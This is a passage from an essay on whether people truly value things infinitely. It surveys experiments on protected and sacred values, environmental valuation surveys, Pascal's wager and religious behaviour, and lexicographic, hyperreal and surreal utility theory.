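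Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found the opposite in environmental scenarios. People with protected values tended to prefer acting to doing nothing, and they more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to. The wording clearly affected people with few protected values, but those with strong ones gave the same answers whether the researchers described the outcomes positively or negatively. Their answers were therefore steadier than those of people who reversed their choice about a disease when the wording changed from deaths to lives saved.

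Baron and Leshner used several tests to see how firm the refusals were. They first gave 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or exposing steelworkers to dangerous chemicals. On average, the students called 57 per cent of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each action they had called unacceptable. They could do so about half the time, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals.

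Lowering the risk had a bigger effect. In another experiment, 49 people played a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a person as having a protected value in a case if she said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even if there was none. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

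| Chance of harm | Cases without a protected value | Cases with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

In the bottom row, people approved the wheat in 43 per cent of the cases where they also said that any harm at all would make it unacceptable. If they had given avoiding harm strict lexical priority, they would have refused every time.

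Respondents may have treated one in ten million as zero. To check this, Baron and Leshner asked another group about risks of 1, 5, 25 or 125 harmful events, such as extinctions. People with protected values responded to both the number of events and the probability, about as strongly as they did for values they hadn't protected. Someone who accepted no exchange at all would have refused regardless of the number.

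The order of the questions also affected the answers. People who rated the risks before stating their principles accepted harms to their protected values 36 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who stated their principles first. The second group may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said.

In the wheat experiment, people still refused most of the time when they had a protected value, even at the lowest risk, so Baron and Leshner go a little too far in calling protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Some of these people may have strict priorities, while others may have a threshold below one in ten million or a very high price. The questions were about policies, so we can't infer from them what people would do in their own lives.

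Another reason to doubt that protected values are lexical priorities is that people have too many of them. Two different goods can't both come before everything else. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and to consider cuts to ten programmes. By a fairly broad definition, between 43 and 71 per cent protected each programme, including preserving paintings in the National Gallery and enforcing laws against killing dolphins. When two protected programmes conflicted, people thought in about two thirds of cases that it would not be immoral to cut either. They seem to have accepted trade-offs when both sides were important.

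### Refusals in surveys about nature

Governments sometimes want to know what a forest or a species is worth to the public. In a *contingent valuation* survey, researchers describe a threat to nature and ask people how much they would pay to prevent it. Some people refuse to name a sum, which economists often take as a sign of lexical preferences.

*Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (Spash and Hanley, 1994) analysed survey answers from 198 members of the public. The survey described a Highland pine wood, home to pine martens and other rare animals, that loggers would clear unless a charitable trust raised enough money to buy it. In all, 148 people said that animals, plants or ecosystems had a right to protection whatever it cost society. But 102 of the 148 also named a sum they would give, and the average offer across the whole sample was £8. The other 46, nearly a quarter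 of the sample, offered nothing, and Spash and Hanley judged that they had lexical preferences.

Offering nothing is an odd sign of infinite value, because someone who put the wood before money should offer everything she could spare, even if she thought it unfair that she had to pay. At least 31 people in the sample offered nothing because they thought the law should protect biodiversity without asking the public for money. Spash and Hanley count them among the 46 and interpret their zeros as a protest against putting a price on a right. That may be right, but people can also protest because they think somebody else should pay. Asking these people how much compensation they would accept for losing the wood would have been more informative, but Spash and Hanley had no funding to do this.

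They also develop a threshold version of lexical preferences from a 1991 American survey by Thomas Stevens and colleagues. In this version, a household puts income first until it reaches some minimum standard of living, and puts wildlife first after that. Suppose the minimum is £14,000. A household with £14,700 would pay up to £700 to prevent any loss of wildlife, large or small. A household with exactly £14,000 would pay nothing, yet no compensation would make up for a loss. This could explain why someone claims an absolute right for animals but offers nothing. But it explains an offer of £8 only if the person's income is exactly £8 above her minimum.

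Real payments are a better test. Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006), in *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, used both hypothetical and real payments for biodiversity. Very few people both consistently gave biodiversity a high priority and were clearly reluctant to trade it for other goods. Those few paid more than the comparison group in both cases. Veisten and colleagues conclude that most apparently lexical answers probably come from people who just value biodiversity highly.

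Some people still refuse when offered larger sums. In *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods*, Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues (2001) had people choose between pairs of items that included public goods, private goods and sums of money. The largest sum was $700 for one group and $9,000 for the other. In both groups, some people's choices looked lexical. Those in the second group may have had a price above $9,000, although the researchers also found a link between lexical choices and a belief in moral duties towards nature.

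Other surveys ask people to choose between packages that differ in several features, including cost. *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa, 2006) treats choices that depend on only some of these features as violations of the continuity axiom. But someone who ignores the cost to save effort, or because she knows she will never have to pay it, would make the same choices.

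Protest isn't always a refusal to pay. According to *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, about 20 per cent of people protest across many surveys. In the paper's own survey on animal welfare, 32 per cent did, many for moral reasons. Most of them still said they would pay something. Researchers who look for lexical preferences only among people who offer nothing will therefore miss many who object to the exchange and include some who don't.

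### Money for a signature

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money to sign statements that contradicted their values. The 43 participants first chose between 62 pairs of statements, such as "You are a dog person" and "You are a cat person", or "You believe in God" and "You do not believe in God". They could then offer to sell each answer for a price between $1 and $100, or keep it out of the auction. If the number rolled on two ten-sided dice was higher than the price, the participant received that number of dollars and had to sign the opposite statement.

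On average, people put 59 per cent of their answers up for sale. They were least willing to sell answers about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives. When 28 participants answered the questions again 6 to 14 months later, 96 per cent of the values they had refused to sell were unchanged.

However, the sums were even smaller than they look, because participants received the average over all the items. A sale at $100 added only about $1.60 to the final payment. Keeping an answer out of the auction therefore shows only that a person wouldn't sign a false statement for a dollar or two. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because few people named prices close to $100. But a man who would have disavowed his belief in God for $50,000 had no way to say so, and would have looked the same as someone who wouldn't do it for any amount.

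Signing a statement also didn't commit anyone to act on it. A woman who ranked innocent lives above any sum of money could have signed a statement that she was willing to kill, taken the money and harmed nobody. If she refused, she was probably protecting her honesty or her self-image, which is closer to following a moral rule than to giving lives lexical priority.

The brain scans suggest the same conclusion. Thirty-two of the participants read the statements one at a time in a scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements about values that they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies associate with moral judgement, and in a part of the left prefrontal cortex associated with retrieving rules. Statements about values they were willing to sell produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex associated with weighing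 costs and benefits. The orbitofrontal cortex, one of the regions that represent value, showed no significant difference, although we might expect sacred values to produce the most activity in such regions if they were just enormous utilities.

The scans are weaker evidence that people process sacred values as rules than Berns and colleagues think, because each of these regions has several functions and the participants were only reading. Even strong evidence from scans would not persuade a formalist about utility, because on that view only choices matter.

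Later studies scanned the brains of people with more extreme commitments. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated their willingness to fight and die for various causes. Their ratings averaged 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They also answered faster about sacred values and showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberation. A review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), counts this among the most direct neural evidence on sacred values, but cautions that the participants were chosen for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to most people.

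People give up nothing by rating a value as beyond any amount of money. Some people do die for a cause, but this shows only that they valued it more than the rest of their lives, as a parent may value a child's survival. To show lexical priority, they would also have to be willing to die for a one-in-a-billion chance of helping the cause.

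## Eternal reward: Pascal's wager and the behaviour of believers

Many Christians and Muslims believe that heaven never ends and that their conduct in this life affects whether they will get there. No other infinite payoff has so many sincere believers. If people can value something infinitely, it should show in how these believers live.

### Pascal's argument

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left an argument about this prize among his notes when he died in 1662. He argued that living a religious life, in the hope of coming to believe, is the best bet for someone who doesn't know whether God exists.

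Pascal began with finite prizes. Suppose God is as likely to exist as not, and living religiously means staking your one life on his existence. A prize of two lives would make this a fair bet, and three would make it a good one. In general, if God exists with probability p, the bet is good when the prize is worth more than 1/p lives. At one chance in a million, that means more than a million lives. But heaven offers infinitely many, so the bet is good at any probability above zero.

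The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the modern version as a decision table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The expected utility of wagering for God is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞,

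because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and no finite loss reduces it. If p is one in a trillion and f₁ is a loss of a billion, the answer is the same. Only someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero escapes.

The best-known objection is that other gods might offer infinite rewards too. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way. This objection concerns the columns of the table, while two others concern the ∞ itself.

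### What goes wrong with ∞

In 1994 the philosopher Edward McClennen pointed out that Pascal's argument relies on maximising expected utility, a rule that the argument's infinite payoff undermines. The usual reason for following that rule is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but a person who values heaven infinitely violates the theorem's continuity axiom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* explains, no gamble between heaven and nothing is worth exactly $1 to her.

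Bartha (2007) shows in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that other axioms fail as well. A believer who gives heaven infinite utility should be indifferent between a 99 per cent chance of it and a 1 per cent chance, since both are worth ∞. Like Lehmann's lottery player, she should also not care what she gets if she misses the main prize, which violates independence. Chen and Rubio make a similar complaint about independence in *Surreal Decisions*.

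These further failures are less serious for Pascal. They suggest only that ∞ is too crude a symbol for what a believer wants, since she can want a better chance of heaven. But the failure of continuity is part of Pascal's view, because anyone who would give up any finite good for any chance of heaven violates that axiom, whatever symbol we use for heaven's value.

The second objection comes from Antony Duff in 1986 and Alan Hájek in 2003. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Your expected utility is

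½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞,

exactly the same as if you had wagered outright. You could also let a lottery with a million tickets decide. You could even forget about God and go out for a hamburger, since there is some chance that you will find religion later anyway. Every act with any chance of leading to belief is tied for best, so the argument gives you no reason to choose one over another.

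Bradley Monton replies that the coin-tosser doesn't get away so easily. If the coin lands tails, she is back where she started and has the same reason to toss again, so she will end up wagering for God. This works with a coin, but not with every device. Suppose she rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and wagers for God if she ever rolls a 1. Her chance of never rolling one is

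3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

### Finer values for heaven

George Schlesinger proposed the obvious remedy, a rule that when the prize is infinite, you should choose the option most likely to win it. Critics found this arbitrary without a general theory behind it. Two later replies provide such a theory.

Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, gives heaven a hyperreal value, such as ω, so that a coin toss for heaven is worth less than heaven. He proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for such utilities, using a weaker form of continuity that allows infinitely small probabilities. A 1/ω chance of heaven is worth exactly 1, so there is a gamble as good as a dollar, although nobody could set up a lottery with those odds.

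The drawback is that ω + 1 is greater than ω, whereas Pascal held that adding one to infinity makes no difference. He presumably also thought that nothing could be better than heaven. Hájek concluded that Pascal needs a value that stays the same when we add to it but falls when we halve it, and thought this impossible. Herzberg constructs a scale with such a value at the top. But to use it and also answer McClennen, he has to assume that the person is indifferent between all outcomes other than heaven. Sylvia Wenmackers gives a simpler answer, that a larger number on the scale doesn't have to correspond to a reward anyone could receive.

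Bartha avoids infinite numbers of this kind by comparing outcomes in pairs. On his definition, heaven is infinitely valuable relative to a pleasant life if you would give up the certainty of that life for any chance of heaven, however small, with some worse outcome otherwise. Relative to heaven, heaven is worth 1 and every earthly outcome is worth 0, while earthly outcomes keep their usual ratios to one another. If you give God's existence probability p, wagering for God is worth p and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth p/2, so you should wager outright. Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, objects that Bartha's system excludes infinitely small probabilities, which should be respectable if infinite utilities are. Someone who gave God's existence such a probability might have no reason to wager.

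Bartha also recognizes that, under his definition, valuing heaven infinitely means preferring any chance of it to every worldly good, so Pascal can't cite its infinite value to persuade someone who lacks that preference. Pascal can only show that people who have the preference are consistent, much as Lehmann does when he compares Pascal's reasoning with that of a patient who would have an operation at any odds. Whether believers have the preference depends on what they would give up for a chance of heaven.

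### What infinite value would require

Suppose a woman thinks that going to church this Sunday will raise her chance of heaven by one in a billion. If heaven is infinitely valuable to her, no trip to the beach is worth missing the service for. A higher wage for Sunday work won't tempt her either, unless she can use the money to improve her chances in some other way.

It should not matter that heaven is decades away, because an infinite reward is still infinite after discounting. If a believer discounts future bliss at 5 per cent a year, an eternity of it starting in 40 years is worth only about three years of bliss today to her, so she puts a finite value on heaven.

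A believer who places infinite value on heaven doesn't have to pray all day, because she may believe that one service a week is enough, or that nothing she does makes any difference. The infinite value affects her choices only when getting a finite good would lower her chance of heaven.

A believer's devotion is also weak evidence that she values heaven infinitely. As Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the wager would persuade everyone Pascal could hope to persuade even if heaven's value were enormous but finite. If his most doubtful reader thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that God exists, heaven only has to be worth more than a billion times what that reader would give up.

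### Church attendance as an investment

In *Household Allocation of Time and Church Attendance* (1975), the economists Azzi and Ehrenberg treated religion as one of several uses of a household's time. In their model, people go to church partly because they enjoy it and partly to gain benefits after death. They tested the model on church membership by state and on surveys of attendance.

The model predicts that people with higher wages will go to church less often, because an hour there costs them more. If the afterlife is their main motive, it also predicts that they will go more as they age. Suppose an hour in church costs a 30-year-old man $20 in lost earnings. If he works instead and saves the money at 3 per cent interest, he will have about $48 at 60, enough to pay for 2.4 hours off work at the same wage. If God counts every hour equally, the man should put off churchgoing.

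Someone who valued heaven infinitely would not reason this way. An American man of 30 has more than a one-in-ten chance of dying before he is 60, and no return on his savings could make up for the risk of dying unsaved. If people behave as the model predicts, and believe that attendance affects their chances of salvation, they are treating heaven as a finite good.

The evidence that they do is mixed. Long and Settle (1977) published further tests in *Household Allocation of Time and Church Attendance*, and Ehrenberg responded with his own replication. He admitted that the evidence was "not totally unambiguous" but thought it supported the general approach. Ulbrich and Wallace (1983) found in *Church attendance, age, and belief in the afterlife* that people's own ratings of how religious they were predicted attendance better than whether they believed in an afterlife. *Church attendance, faith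 and the allocation of time* links higher hourly wages in Australia to lower attendance, as the model predicts, but also to weaker faith. High earners may therefore go less because they believe less, rather than because their time is worth more.

The effect of age is also hard to interpret, because older people often grew up in more religious times. The sociologist Reginald Bibby told the Church Times that belief in an afterlife declines with age, so growing belief probably doesn't explain the effect. Belief and practice also don't always change together over time. A study of American surveys up to 2014, reproduced by Lumen Learning, found that people prayed less and attended fewer services while becoming slightly more likely to believe in an afterlife.

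Changes in the law give a cleaner test of whether people trade church for finite goods. In 2008 Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman studied American states that had repealed their bans on Sunday trading. Church attendance and donations fell after the repeals. Allowing shops to open had not changed anyone's religious beliefs, so some people apparently gave up church to shop or work on Sundays, though they may not have thought that missing church endangered their souls.

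Churches also offer friendship and help in hard times. In *A City of God*, Cavalcanti, Iyer and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to Brazilian data and found that it took both this support and belief in an afterlife to explain what people put into their churches. Together, the two were worth an average of 9.6 per cent of a person's annual consumption. The model assumes finite values, so it can't show whether anyone's value for heaven is infinite.

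### Hell, growth and crime

In 2003 Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary compared countries and reported that, at the same level of church attendance, economies grew faster where more people believed in heaven and especially in hell. For a given level of belief, economies grew more slowly where attendance was higher. They proposed that belief makes people more honest and hard-working, while services use up time and money.

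A country's growth can also affect its religion, so Barro and McCleary relied on differences in belief that they could predict from other facts, such as whether the country had a state religion. This works only if a state religion has no other effect on growth, which is doubtful. In 2012 Steven Durlauf, Andros Kourtellos and Chih Ming Tan largely reproduced the results, but the results did not hold when they made reasonable changes to the list of other influences on growth. They concluded that the analysis gives no usable evidence about religion's effect on the economy.

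Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla compared crime rates in 67 countries with survey answers from 143,197 people about belief in heaven and hell. After controlling for the other belief, they found less crime in countries where more people believed in hell and more crime where more people believed in heaven. They suggested that fear of punishment deters crime and that faith in a forgiving God may weaken the deterrent.

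This is not what we would expect if believers valued heaven infinitely and thought that crime could keep them out. Losing heaven would then be infinitely bad, and the prospect should deter them even if hell did not exist. But the correlations are weak evidence about what believers do. Belief in heaven and belief in hell usually go together, so estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on the countries where one is much more common than the other. Police forces also differ in how much crime they record. And if countries with more believers in hell have less crime, the believers may not be the ones obeying the law. Even if they are, they need not see hell as infinitely bad, since finite punishments such as prison also deter people.

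### A prophecy and a soul for sale

Experiments can measure individual choices more directly. In 2011, followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected Christ to take believers up to heaven on 21 May. Shortly before that date, Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered some of them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all preferred the $5 to any of the later sums. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but set no date, were willing to wait for sums much smaller than $500.

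Someone who turns down $500 for $5 and cares only about the money must think there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the $500 would be of any use to her. The followers therefore seem to have been sincere. But we can't tell how much they valued heaven, because a person who is sure the world is ending has no use for later money, however good or bad the next life is.

An experiment by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, reported in 2000, was closer to Pascal's wager. They offered students $2 to sign a paper selling their souls, with a note at the bottom saying it was not binding. Most refused at first, although many struggled to explain why. Pascal's reasoning would justify refusing any sum if there were the slightest chance that the contract counted. But the researchers offered only $2, and someone who refused that because the paper made her uncomfortable might well sign for $2,000.

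### Why most believers lead ordinary lives

The Catholic Church teaches that deliberately missing Sunday mass without a good reason is a grave sin, and that people who die without repenting of such sins go to hell. Well under half of American Catholics attend every week. Those who stay at home appear to be risking an eternity in hell for a small benefit, such as extra sleep.

Many of these believers probably doubt the doctrine. But doubt alone doesn't explain their behaviour if they value heaven infinitely, because even a 1 per cent chance of losing something infinitely good is infinitely bad. Doubt explains it only if they are certain the doctrine is false, value heaven finitely, or tend to ignore small chances. Discounting also implies a finite value, because if people discount heaven until it matters less than an hour's sleep, its value to them when they decide is finite.

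Weakness of will is different, because people can value something more than their conduct shows. Saint Augustine recalled praying as a young man for chastity, "but not yet", and he was ashamed of the delay. People who act against their own values often feel such shame, and they may also try to bind themselves, for example by arranging to go to church with a friend. Someone who calmly plans to spend every Sunday at the golf course and never regrets it probably isn't weak-willed.

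Doctrine gives believers a better defence. Pascal belonged to the Jansenists, a Catholic movement which held that salvation depends on God's grace and that nobody can earn it. If a person's acts don't affect her chance of heaven, its infinite value is the same whatever she does, so she can choose by comparing ordinary goods. But many people think their acts do matter. *The Greying Church* (Papyrakis and Selvaretnam, 2009) cites a 2002 Newsweek poll in which 75 per cent said that what people do on earth determines whether they get into heaven.

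Believers can also hope to repent later. In the published version of the paper, *The greying church*, longer lives encourage people to postpone religion, particularly where doctrine doesn't link salvation to when they become religious. The Roman emperor Constantine waited until shortly before his death in 337 to be baptised. Many Christians of his time did the same, since baptism washed away all earlier sins. It seems that someone who valued heaven infinitely shouldn't risk dying suddenly before baptism, but waiting might have given her the best chance of heaven if she feared that sins after baptism would be harder to forgive.

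Finite valuation explains more of this conduct than the other accounts. It predicts that people will go to church less when the shops open or their wages rise, and that they will put religion off when death seems far away. In a comment quoted by British Religion in Numbers, Papyrakis and Selvaretnam similarly say that present benefits probably weigh more with people than a distant and uncertain afterlife. But a believer who values heaven infinitely, and is sure that God will forgive a missed service, would also skip church to go shopping.

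### Martyrs and monks

Some believers do give up everything. In 203 the Roman authorities in Carthage condemned Perpetua, a young mother still nursing her baby, because she would not renounce Christianity. She could have saved her life by offering a sacrifice for the emperor.

Suppose Perpetua was 90 per cent sure of going to heaven if she refused, and thought she would lose it if she gave in. Refusing was then the better choice as long as heaven was worth more than about 1.1 times the rest of her life on earth. Martyrs usually seem confident of their reward, so even a modest finite value could explain what they do. Perpetua may also have refused out of loyalty, as people refuse to betray a friend, without weighing up what she would gain.

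Monks can provide stronger evidence, because they give up a great deal for a possibly small increase in their chance of heaven. A monk might think that he has a 90 per cent chance of heaven if he lives an ordinary Christian life and a 91 per cent chance if he enters a monastery. If he enters for that reason alone, he must value heaven at least 100 times as much as what he gives up. But many monks enjoy the quiet and the company, so they may be giving up less than it seems.

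The best candidates for people who value heaven infinitely are hermits who keep adding to their hardships. In the fifth century, Simeon Stylites lived on top of a pillar in Syria for more than 30 years. If a hermit spends another year on his pillar to raise his chance of heaven from 99 to 99.1 per cent, he must value heaven at least 1,000 times as much as avoiding that year of hardship. He might do the same for one chance in a billion, but nobody can offer him that choice with odds he would believe.

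## What could replace the real numbers, and whether choices could show the need

Suppose a hermit would spend another year on his pillar for any increase, however small, in his chance of heaven. No real-valued utility function fits him, but he could still rank every gamble consistently and obey three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s what kind of utility would describe him.

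### Lists of numbers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that expected utility theory still works without the continuity axiom, but may need more than one number for each outcome. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state his theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a list of numbers for each outcome can represent them. To compare two gambles, the agent averages each entry separately and prefers the gamble with the higher average in the first entry where the averages differ.

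Take the offer of ten dollars for a small risk of death. Someone who thinks death is infinitely bad could assign (−1, 0) to death, (0, 0) to her present situation and (0, 10) to having ten dollars more. A gamble that kills her with probability p and otherwise pays the ten dollars is then worth

p × (−1, 0) + (1 − p) × (0, 10) = (−p, 10 − 10p).

If p is above zero, the first entry is negative and she refuses. If p is exactly zero, the first entries are equal and her choice depends on the ten dollars.

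With n possible outcomes, n − 1 entries are always enough, so three outcomes need at most two. If one entry is enough, the agent satisfies continuity and has an ordinary real-valued utility. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains the extra entries by sorting improvements into levels, each of which needs its own entry. Roughly, two improvements are on the same level if a small enough chance of the bigger one is worth less than the smaller one for certain. Gaining $10 and gaining $1,000 are on the same level for most people. For the woman who refuses any risk of death, gaining $10 and staying alive are on different levels.

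The lists can be rewritten in more ways than an ordinary utility scale without changing the choices they represent. Besides changing the zero and unit of each entry, we can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. The official who ranks policies by (lives, dollars) would make the same choices if we wrote (lives, dollars + 1,000 × lives), because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. The added $1,000 per life therefore doesn't mean that the official would trade a life for $1,000.

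Hausner's theorem doesn't cover everyone who violates continuity, because it assumes independence. Lehmann's lottery player, who doesn't care about a free magazine when there is a chance of a week in Hawaii, violates both axioms, so no list of utilities of the kind Hausner describes can represent her preferences.

### Infinite and infinitely small numbers

A single number can replace the list if the number system contains infinite values. If ω is larger than every real number, the official can score each policy as

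lives × ω + dollars.

One life scores ω, which is more than any number of dollars. *Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty* gives a similar translation that replaces an ordered list with infinitely small numbers.

The simplest system of this kind uses powers of one infinitely small number, ε. Alexander recommends it for tasks not far from ordinary reinforcement learning. A typical value is 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε, where ε⁻¹ is infinite. To compare two values, we look at the lowest power of ε whose coefficients differ, so 999,999ε⁵ is smaller than 0.00001ε⁴. Any programmer could implement this. But the values ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on are each infinitely larger than the one before, and the system has no value larger than all of them. Alexander thinks a generally intelligent machine should be able to attempt tasks that need such a value.

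The hyperreal numbers contain such values. Each hyperreal comes from an endless sequence of real numbers, and Alexander and Pedersen explain how to compare two of them by imagining an election. Each position votes for whichever sequence has the larger number there. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … beats 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, … because all but the first thousand positions vote for it. It beats every other constant sequence in the same way, so it represents an infinite number.

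Some elections are harder to decide, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, … against ½, ½, ½, …, where the even positions vote for the first sequence and the odd positions for the second. The system needs a rule that picks a winner in every such case without contradictions such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Logicians have proved that suitable rules exist, but that nobody can describe one explicitly. Alexander considers this a severe and perhaps fatal problem for using hyperreals as rewards in practice, though they can still be useful in proofs.

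Hyperreals obey the usual rules of arithmetic, and between any two of their levels of infinity there is another. Ord notes that simple lists cannot represent all these levels. Schervish and colleagues cite Joseph Halpern's examples of preferences that a numerical utility with infinite values can represent but a lexicographic system cannot. But an agent who satisfies Hausner's axioms and faces only finitely many possible outcomes does not need this extra detail, because a list already represents all her choices.

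We don't need the voting rule for many lexical rankings either. Rizza (2015) shows how to represent them in extensions of the real numbers, in most cases without the axiom of choice, the assumption mathematicians use to prove that such rules exist.

The surreal numbers, which John Conway discovered while studying games such as Go, include all the well-known systems of this kind. Each surreal number is the simplest one that lies above one set of earlier numbers and below another. For example, the simplest number above 0 and below 1 is ½. The simplest number above 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω, and the simplest above all of those but below ω is ω − 1. This construction doesn't need a voting rule. Alexander thinks surreals are the most promising rewards for a generally intelligent machine, but he hesitates to call them practical because all but the simplest require elaborate software. He also argues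 that no computer program could interpret every possible surreal reward.

### What hyperreal values gain and lose

Ord argues that economists and philosophers have been too quick to change their values to avoid infinite totals. His hyperreal totals distinguish endless series that would otherwise all total ∞. An average can also separate 1, 1, 1, … from 2, 2, 2, …, but it is the same for 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, …, even though the second series is worse at the first step. The hyperreal totals of those two series are ω and ω − 1.

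Hyperreals can also give a value to the St. Petersburg game. Suppose every dollar is equally valuable and the prizes start at $2. Ord adds up the possible prizes' contributions to the expected value in order of size, up to a prize of ω, and gets the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but a one-in-a-billion chance of ω is worth more. No gamble with a real-numbered chance of ω and otherwise nothing is exactly as good as the game, so the continuity axiom fails. Ord thinks it reasonable either to give up the axiom or to allow infinitely small probabilities.

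However, the value depends on the order of addition. If we add up the contributions toss by toss instead, we get 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, which is infinitely more for the same game. Doubling the prizes should also double the value, but with Ord's first method the doubled game is worth 2 less than twice the original. The prizes are now $4, $8, $16 and so on, so one fewer of them fits below any given limit. Ord suggests adding up the outcomes by probability, from worst to best, as a possible remedy.

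He admits several other problems:

- **The voting rule can affect the answer.** The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has the running totals 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. It is infinitely large if the odd positions win the election and infinitely negative if the even ones do. Ord calls such cases indeterminate.
- **Different infinite totals can coincide.** An endless series of periods worth ω each ought to be worth ω × ω. But the series 1, 3, 5, … has the same total, although it is worse in every period.
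- **An infinite price guarantees regret.** Like Ben, someone who put an infinite value on the St. Petersburg game would be disappointed by every prize. But any finite price is too low, because a shortened game with enough tosses is worth more.
- **Tiny chances can still dominate.** Any real chance of an infinite good beats every finite good. Ord suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand, and that changing the values won't help.

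The third problem leads Ord to suggest giving up the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible prizes. A bounded utility function keeps that principle and also avoids the first two problems, so convenience is not the only reason to use one. Ord is concerned with how we should evaluate options. His method would let us describe a person with infinite values, but we would still need evidence that such people exist.

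### When real numbers run out

Alexander's claim that some things are beyond the real numbers rests on a theorem about measurement. Suppose there is an endless series of items, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each *significantly* better than the last, and another item, y, that is significantly better than all of them. Alexander says that a real-valued measure f is accurate if there is a fixed amount r, above zero, such that one item is significantly better than another exactly when its score is at least r higher. No accurate measure exists for this series. After n steps,

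f(xₙ) ≥ f(x₀) + n × r,

so the scores eventually pass any number we might assign to y. If r is 0.001 and y scores 1,000 more than x₀, there is room for only a million steps.

The argument depends almost entirely on r, the minimum gap. Without it, we could score the series ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, give y a score of 1, and keep every item in the right order. Alexander notes that any real-valued measure that respects the order must bunch the later scores together like this. With these scores, all the items after the 20th fall within less than a millionth of a point, so small measurement errors would hide the differences between them.

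Alexander's theorem matters only when the improvements don't shrink, so the gap also needs a justification independent of the order of preference. Suppose a thirsty person is offered ½ litre of juice, ¾ of a litre, ⅞ of a litre and so on. She prefers each amount to the one before and prefers a full litre to all of them. If "significantly better" meant only "preferred", the theorem would imply that real numbers can't measure her preferences for juice or even its volume, though they can measure both.

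We can use gambles to test whether they do. Suppose that x₁ is as good as a coin toss between x₀ and x₂, that x₂ is as good as a toss between x₁ and x₃, and so on. Then all the steps are equal, and a 1/n chance of xₙ, with x₀ otherwise, is as good as x₁ for certain. Since y is better than every xₙ, any chance of y, with x₀ otherwise, is better than x₁ for certain. This violates the continuity axiom, so Alexander's theorem applies to the same people as before.

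Ann's preferences don't meet this condition, because each further year of life is worth half as much to her as the one before. Someone who thinks no number of years as an oyster could match Haydn's life might not meet it either. We would have to test infinitely many coin tosses to show that the steps in a person's endless series stay equal.

### Why no finite set of choices is enough

Suppose the official's second good ranges from 0 to 100 dollars. As long as the results of each policy are certain, we could describe her choices with a list, but an ordinary score works just as well:

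101 × lives + dollars.

One extra life adds 101 to the score, and losing dollars can subtract at most 100. The score therefore matches every choice she makes, even though a life is worth only $101 on this score.

Gambles can't reveal the difference if all the chances we offer are multiples of 1/1,000. With a weight of 101, a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a life scores only 0.101, which is less than the score for a certain $100, even though the official prefers the chance. Raising the weight to 100,001 fixes this. Two gambles that differ in expected lives must differ by at least 1/1,000 of a life, which now adds at least 100.001 to the score, again more than the dollars can take away.

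This weight also fails for a chance of 1 in 10,000. The official still prefers that chance to $100, but its score is only about 10. Raising the weight to 1,000,001 makes it fit again. For any finite record of her choices, we can find the smallest difference in expected lives that decided one of them, and make the weight large enough for that difference to outweigh any sum of money in the record. A person who made one choice every second for 80 years would make about 2.5 billion choices, so some finite weight would fit them all.

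Ruling out every weight would take an endless series of choices, with ever finer chances or ever larger sums of money. The blue button does the same with ever longer waits, but no one lives long enough to press it that many times. The researchers who tested monkeys with juice acknowledged that their experiment had this limit.

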